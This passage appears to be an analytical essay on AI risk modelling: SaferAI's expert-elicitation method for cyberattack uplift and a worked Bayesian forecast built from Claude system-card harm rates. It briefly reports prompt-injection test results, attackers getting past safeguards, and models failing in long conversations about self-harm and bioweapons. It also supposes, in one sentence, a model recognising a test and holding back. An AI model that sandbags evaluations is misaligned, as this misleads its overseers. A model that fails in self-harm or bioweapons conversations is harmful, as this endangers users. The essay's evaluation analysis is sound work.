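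The discussions may have caused part of the split, because the experts talked only within their own group and had already discussed four puzzles before the fifth. One expert in the lower group wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. The five estimates therefore provide less evidence than five independent opinions would, for the same reason that similar prompts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

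### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 the same research group, SaferAI, published a fuller method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method divides a scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the steps of an attack and the damage. The group first estimates each quantity without AI, mostly from past cases, then asks experts how a model of a given ability would change it.

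The method uses benchmark tasks to represent levels of ability, with about five tasks for each quantity being estimated. For each task, an expert imagines a model that solves it more than nine times in ten, can do everything easier, and usually fails at anything harder. The expert then gives a best guess for the quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a range for the total harm.

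Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part in two rounds. The estimate without AI shows how the parts fit together:

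10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates while playing five invented experts. The team also had it repeat the ransomware exercise as a check. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's.

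The models of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

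### What happens when the steps multiply

Uncertainty grows quickly when several uncertain probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the best guesses for the chance of success at each are 40, 25 and 10 per cent, which gives the whole attack a 1 per cent chance of success. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the chance for the whole attack could be anywhere from 0.125 to 8 per cent, a 64-fold range.

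If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the typical error would be a factor of about 3.3, giving a range of 0.3 to 3.3 per cent. But an expert who overestimates how useful AI is at one step will probably overestimate it at the others too, so the wider range is often more realistic. The December method allows for this by taking each set of simulated values from a single expert, which keeps that person's optimism or pessimism consistent throughout the attack.

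Modest improvements at each step also multiply. If a model raised each step's chance of success by half, to 60, 37.5 and 15 per cent, the whole attack would succeed 3.4 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as before.

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step is valid only if each probability describes attackers who have already passed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all criminal groups succeed at each of three steps 60 per cent of the time, and the other half never succeed at any. The average success rate at each step is then 30 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 2.7 per cent. The true figure is 10.8 per cent, because only skilled groups reach the second step. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to assume success at the previous step, but people may find this hard to do consistently.

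A mean score adds another source of error, because it doesn't record which tasks a model solved. Consider two invented models on a benchmark of 40 tasks. Only the ten hardest tasks require the skill that an attacker needs for the second step of the attack above:

| | Easy tasks solved (of 20) | Medium (of 10) | Hardest (of 10) | Mean score | Chance of second step | Chance of whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
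| Model A | 16 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Model B | 13 | 3 | 4 | 50% | 75% | 3% |

Both models score 50 per cent, but an attack with Model B's help is three times as likely to succeed. Averaging over difficulty levels can hide a dangerous ability, just as averaging over subjects can.

Asking about the hardest task a model can solve is a sensible way to avoid this problem, but it assumes that models solve tasks in order of difficulty. Model B solves four of the hardest tasks but fails seven easy ones. The "hardest task" can also be derived from a mean score. Murray and colleagues did this to place Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their scale, converting its Cybench score of 55 per cent into a single "hardest task". They acknowledge that this kind of conversion is only approximate when a model doesn't solve tasks in order of difficulty.

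### Are these estimates worth having?

The best argument for such a mapping is that other people can correct it. Someone who thinks that ransomware groups make 100 attacks a year, not 200, can halve the $102 million estimate and keep the other assumptions, which they couldn't do with a verdict of "high risk". The pilot also showed that its experts disagreed about whether contest puzzles resemble real malware work. Researchers could investigate that with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI.

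Critics can also add factors that the risk model omits. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, so their results don't account for safeguards. Suppose only one criminal group in four could get past the safeguards in the pilot's scenario. With the mean estimate for the hardest puzzle, the chance of success would be 0.25 × 58 + 0.75 × 25 = 33 per cent, much closer to the original 25 per cent than to 58.

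The main weakness is that nobody has the outcomes needed to check the estimates. Attackers rarely disclose their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so there is no record of how often real groups succeed with AI models of different abilities. Such a record might show whether 38 or 70 per cent was the better estimate. The method's developers tested one expert reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot planted errors, not that the remaining numbers were right. The panels are also small, so replacing two or three people could change the result substantially.

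The mappings also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 per cent by October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so anyone using the mapping now should look for a newer score and may well find that the leading models solve nearly all the tasks.

The pilot's estimate stops at 40 to 65 per cent, and its hardest puzzle took the fastest human team less than a day. The mapping therefore gives the same answer for a model that can only just solve that puzzle and one that can work on an attack for weeks. If a model recognised the test and held back, its score would understate its ability.

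The December method calls for benchmarks that the best models are still far from completing, so experts must repeat the work whenever models catch up. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to consider 50 sets of estimates (ten quantities at five levels of ability) in each of two rounds. The process takes weeks or months, and a new generation of models could arrive before it is finished.

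## How can a forecaster turn one published figure into an estimate?

Suppose a forecaster has only one published figure, which is that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53 per cent of harmful requests on claude.ai and so failed on 0.47 per cent. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.08 points. The test used single-message prompts and a near-final version of the site's system prompt, without the extra monitoring that Anthropic uses in production.

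The results table omits the number of prompts, the share in each policy area and the judge's error rates. A forecaster can estimate the number of prompts from the margins of error. If these are ordinary 95 per cent margins for independent prompts, the claude.ai test used about 28,000 prompts and the API test, with a margin of 0.73 percentage points, used about 3,600.

### A question with a public answer

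The forecaster needs an event that somebody else can check. One candidate builds on the 2025 estimates of Mengesha and colleagues: 12 million American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, a bad response in a third of them, and 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. The question could then be:

*Will the database list, by 31 December 2027, at least one case in which Claude encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in a conversation with an American user on claude.ai between 1 September 2026 and 31 August 2027?*

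The question covers every Claude model because a news report may not name the version. Fable 5.1 was also the newest version for only ten weeks, until Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. A forecaster who uses one model's figure for the whole year assumes that the others behave similarly.

### From the figure to a forecast

The target quantity is the share of claude.ai conversations about suicide or self-harm in which Claude responds badly. The published figure covers single replies to all kinds of harmful request, so it needs several corrections. A forecaster can't make such corrections without knowing exactly what a figure measures. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI test on which three models scored 97.1, 99.8 and 96.3 per cent, and complains that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures.

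A forecaster can correct the published figure for errors made by the judge that labels responses as harmful. If the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.15 per cent of harmless ones, a reported rate of 0.47 per cent implies a true rate of 0.36 per cent. Other plausible error rates give a true rate of 0.18 or 0.67 per cent.

**Category.** With 16 areas of equal size, the reported rate for this area could be anything from 0 to 7.5 per cent. The forecaster has no reason to think it is better or worse than average, so the central estimate stays at 0.36 per cent, but it could be wrong by up to a factor of five either way.

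A long conversation gives the model several chances to fail. With ten chances, the failure rate per conversation is at least 0.36 per cent, the rate for a single chance, and by Jensen's inequality at most 3.5 per cent. Multiplying the single-chance rate by five gives an estimate of 1.8 per cent.

In real use, distressed people's messages differ from test prompts, and production monitoring may catch some failures. These differences could raise or lower the failure rate, so the forecaster keeps it at 1.8 per cent but allows for it being three times too high or too low. The number of conversations is also a guess. If Americans have 24 million such conversations with all chatbots during the year, and 3 per cent are on claude.ai, Claude has 720,000.

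A forecaster can estimate the prior probability that Claude has at least one database entry from three reference classes. At the 2025 rate of one entry per million conversations, the expected number for Claude is 0.72. At the 2024 rate of one per two million, it is 0.36. If the seven chatbots in the election study had shared the 12 entries for 2025 equally, each would have had 1.7. The chance of at least one entry is $1-e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the expected number, which gives 51, 30 and 82 per cent respectively. Weighting these by 50, 30 and 20 per cent gives a prior of 51 per cent.

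Anthropic publishes this test with each release, and Fable 5.1's API result was worse than its predecessors', so the company is probably not picking the best of many tests. But it still chose the judge and the settings, which could have lowered the rate. Multiplying the rate by 1.5 to allow for this gives 2.7 per cent.

**Update.** Claude now appears to fail in 2.7 per cent of these conversations, against a third for chatbots in general. Taken literally, that would cut the expected number of entries by a factor of twelve. But the 2.7 per cent is itself very uncertain, so the forecaster should apply only part of the cut:

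new expected number = old expected number × (2.7 ÷ 33.3)^w

The weight $w$ is 0 for a forecaster who ignores the figure and 1 for one who trusts the corrected rate completely. If the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule gives

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Each variance is the square of the base-10 logarithm of a factor of uncertainty. A factor of two gives 0.09, three gives 0.23 and five gives 0.49. The judge and selection each contribute a factor of two, tries and real use each contribute a factor of three, and the category contributes a factor of five, so the variances add up to 1.13. If Claude could plausibly differ from the average chatbot by a factor of three, the prior variance is 0.23 and $w$ is 0.17.

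The expected numbers therefore fall by about 35 per cent, and the forecast falls from 51 to 38 per cent. Someone who put the published 0.47 per cent straight into the formula, with $w$ equal to 1, would have got 1 per cent.

### Which assumption matters most?

The simplest way to find out is to change one input at a time and leave the others at their central values:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast at low | Forecast at high |
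|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published failure rate | 0.39% | 0.47% | 0.55% | 37% | 39% |
| True rate after correcting for the judge | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.67% | 35% | 41% |
| This area compared with the average area | × 0.2 | × 1 | × 5 | 31% | 46% |
| Whole conversation compared with one reply | × 1 | × 5 | × 10 | 31% | 42% |
| Real use compared with the test | × 0.33 | × 1 | × 3 | 33% | 44% |
| Allowance for selection | × 0.75 | × 1.5 | × 3 | 35% | 42% |
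| Weight on the figure, *w* | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 51% | 20% |
| Claude's share of conversations | 1% | 3% | 10% | 23% | 69% |
| Reference class | 2024 rate only | all three | equal shares only | 21% | 67% |

Anthropic's published margin of error changes the forecast by two points. Claude's share of conversations and the choice of reference class, neither of which depends on the test, each change it by 46 points. Even if every failure in the test had been about suicide or self-harm, the forecast would rise only to 52 per cent, because the published figure has so little weight in it.

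Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The forecast is 8 per cent if Claude has a 1 per cent share and the 2024 rate applies, and 79 per cent if it has a 10 per cent share and the 2025 rate applies. Setting every input to its worst value at once would overstate the uncertainty, since that combination is very unlikely.

A forecaster who has to bet needs one probability, but should get it by averaging the forecast over the possible inputs instead of using only the central ones. If shares of 1, 3 and 10 per cent were equally likely, the average forecast would be 43 per cent, compared with 38 per cent using the 3 per cent share alone, because the high share raises the forecast by more than the low share reduces it. The range is also worth publishing, because two people who both say 40 per cent may differ greatly in how far new data would move them, and a reader can't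 see that from the single number.

### What to ask for next

The sensitivity table is a rough guide to which data would help, but it misses one effect. Learning an input also removes its error, which increases the weight that the rest of the test deserves. To rank requests, the forecaster should recalculate both the estimate and $w$ for a plausible low answer and a plausible high one:

| Request | Forecast after a low answer | Forecast after a high answer | Difference (points) |
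|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of these conversations (1% or 10%) | 23% | 69% | 46 |
| Failure rate in a large test of long conversations on this subject (1% or 30%) | 23% | 55% | 32 |
| Number of the 12 database entries for 2025 that involve Claude (none or three) | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| Human check of the judge's verdicts | 34% | 41% | 7 |
| More prompts in the same test | 37% | 39% | 2 |

The second request would replace the guesses about both the category and the number of tries and would double $w$ to 0.36, so it moves the forecast more than either guess does in the sensitivity table.

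The database is public, so anyone can make the third check in about an hour. It should come first, even though it would probably change the forecast less than the first two. Only Anthropic can supply a good figure for Claude's share. A developer that wants to help forecasters would do more good by publishing rough usage by topic than by reporting its harmless rate to another decimal place.

### What the detailed tables add

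The forecaster can check the guesses for this question because Anthropic publishes separate results on suicide and self-harm. In the test of single messages on claude.ai, the model had no failures in this area. The card also covers long conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user based on an expert's description. The tested model behaved appropriately throughout in 94 per cent of these conversations, with a margin of error of 7 points. That margin suggests a sample of about 50 conversations, so the model probably failed in three.

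From the summary, the forecaster had therefore overestimated the failure rate for single replies, which was below the assumed 0.36 per cent, and underestimated the rate for whole conversations, which was 6 per cent, more than three times the assumed 1.8. Replacing the guesses with the 6 per cent figure, and allowing for the small sample, raises $w$ to 0.31 and gives a forecast of 39 per cent. This is close to the earlier 38 per cent, partly by luck.

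The results for the other models in the same table also make it more reasonable to use one figure for the whole year. On claude.ai, those models behaved appropriately in 90 to 100 per cent of long conversations on this subject, and the margins of error are too wide to distinguish them from Fable 5.1.

Through the API, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in only 60 per cent of these conversations. That 40 per cent failure rate is slightly worse than the one-third estimated for chatbots in general, although the two tests used different standards. For a forecaster interested in apps built on the API, whose developers may add few safeguards, this evidence gives no reason to lower the base rate, even though the overall API failure rate of 5.33 per cent would have seemed to justify lowering it.

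Long conversations change the picture in other areas too:

| Area and setting | Failures on single messages | Failures in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 0% | 6% |
| Suicide and self-harm, API | 0.70% | 40% |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 0.02% | 0% |
| Child safety, API | 0.10% | 16% |
| Election integrity, claude.ai | 0% | 12% |
| Election integrity, API | 0.33% | 10% |

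Anthropic warns against comparing the long-conversation scores between areas, because each has its own grading rubric. Comparisons across a row aren't exact either, because the simulated users were trying to steer the model towards harm. But the differences are large enough to show that a multiplier of five was too cautious for most of these rows.

The overall rate also hides a large difference between areas. Most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 through the API came from prompts about illegal substances. If the 16 areas had equal shares of the prompts, Fable 5.1's failure rate on drugs was at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's. Someone forecasting drug harms from the overall rate would probably have started with too low an estimate.

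A forecaster of biological misuse who relied on the overall harmless rate would have missed a more worrying change. On claude.ai, that rate differs by only 0.01 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But in long conversations about biological weapons, the failure rate rose between the two models from 6 to 27 per cent through the API and from 8 to 11 per cent on claude.ai. These tests exclude the classifiers that screen biology requests in production, so they measure only one layer of protection.

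Sometimes a published figure mostly describes a different model from the one it names. In Gray Swan's coding test, 9.26 per cent of prompt injection attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 served 95 per cent of the requests that got a valid response, because a cybersecurity classifier had redirected them. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By the rule of three, that puts its own failure rate below about 0.8 per cent on such requests, though they may have been easier than the ones the classifier caught. A forecaster can use the 9.26 per cent figure to estimate the risk for a customer whose requests go through the same classifier, but not to estimate how often Fable 5.1 itself fails.

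### Several good figures are not several pieces of evidence

Treating several good numbers from the same document as independent evidence can lower an estimate too far. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's harmless rates were 99.98 per cent for child safety, 100 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 99.43 per cent for disordered eating. If a forecaster gave each of these rates and the overall rate a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and multiplied the four ratios, the result would be 0.06, which would reduce a 10 per cent chance of high risk to 0.7 per cent.

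The four figures come from the same developer, model and general method, and the overall rate may include the other three, so a correlation of 0.8 between their errors is a much better guess than zero. With that correlation, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the four figures provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The combined likelihood ratio is then 0.5 to the power 1.2, or 0.44, and the chance of high risk falls only to 4.7 per cent.

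Several test results can share the same error. Anthropic discloses that Gray Swan mislabelled results in earlier system cards. A change in the API's default had switched reasoning on in runs labelled "without thinking", which affected several models in both the coding and the computer-use tests. A forecaster who treated those tests as separate confirmations would have counted one mistake several times.

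Results for different models can also share a cause. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models. The company notes that low scores for those models are therefore expected. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could come from the choice of prompts, and a second test built the same way would repeat the advantage. OpenAI reduced a related problem by taking half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data.

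Even a small outside test with its own prompts, judge and simulated users would add much more. It would still share some errors with the developer's test if the model recognised both as tests.

### Do forecasters update this way?

Experts can disagree widely about how much a test result should change an estimate. In the SaferAI pilot on hacking puzzles, five experts in two groups saw the same puzzles and the same starting probability. In their final estimates for a model that could solve the hardest puzzle, one group raised the odds of a successful attack to a little under twice the starting odds, while the other raised them to between seven and nine times the starting odds.

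Some experienced readers discount results heavily without writing down a formula. On the OpenAI test with the unclear description, the failure rate rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 3.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz thought the earlier score was too high for a realistic test and concluded only that GPT-5.5 was probably similar or modestly worse. With a weight of 0.17, an eighteenfold rise would multiply the estimated risk by about 1.6, which is roughly consistent with his conclusion.

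Developers' own judgements are often no more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's decisions about dangerous-capability thresholds as ultimately based on "vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. He agrees that the new model's biological test results did not cross the next threshold, but wants to know what result would have. Unless the developer specifies that result in advance, nobody can tell whether a test could have changed the decision.

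### Can't the adjustments justify any answer?

A sceptic could object that the calculation has nine adjustable inputs, and that defensible choices for just two of them gave estimates from 8 to 79 per cent. A forecaster who wanted a frightening or reassuring answer could choose inputs that produce it.

This criticism is fair when the calculation is made after seeing the figure. But the unadjusted forecast of 1 per cent also rests on assumptions. It treats the judge as perfect, the area as average, each person as sending one message and the test as similar to real use. The long-conversation results contradict at least one of these assumptions.

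The remedy is to settle the procedure before the next card appears. The forecaster writes down the question, the reference classes and their weights, the multipliers and the rule for $w$, and leaves a blank for the published rate. When the card comes out, the forecaster only has to fill in the blank. Anyone who dislikes the result can still change an input, but the change will be visible.

The written plan should also say what happens if the developer changes the test. The harmless rate of 98.76 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 94.67 per cent through the API, because the older test was in English only and Anthropic was still adding policy areas and replacing prompts. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also replaced its test of long conversations about influence operations with one that counts partial help as harmful. A sensible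 rule is to use only comparisons in which the developer has rerun the older models on the new test, as Anthropic did in its main table.

Forecasters can test the procedure by scoring its forecasts afterwards, but this takes many questions. One outcome proves very little, since an event with a 38 per cent chance fails to happen most of the time. If a forecaster had many independent questions like this one, and 38 per cent were the right probability for each, it would take roughly 25 of them to show on the Brier score that the full procedure beats the face-value forecast of 1 per cent. It would take over 200 to show that it beats the bare prior of 51 per cent.

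No one will have 200 such questions about a single model. A forecaster could get closer to that number by applying the same written procedure to every major release, in several areas of harm and for several developers, and recording the face-value forecast and the bare prior each time. Forecasts about the same model would often be right or wrong together, so the number of independent outcomes would grow more slowly than the number of questions. If the bare prior kept doing as well as the full procedure, the forecaster should set $w$ closer to zero and spend the time finding better reference classes.
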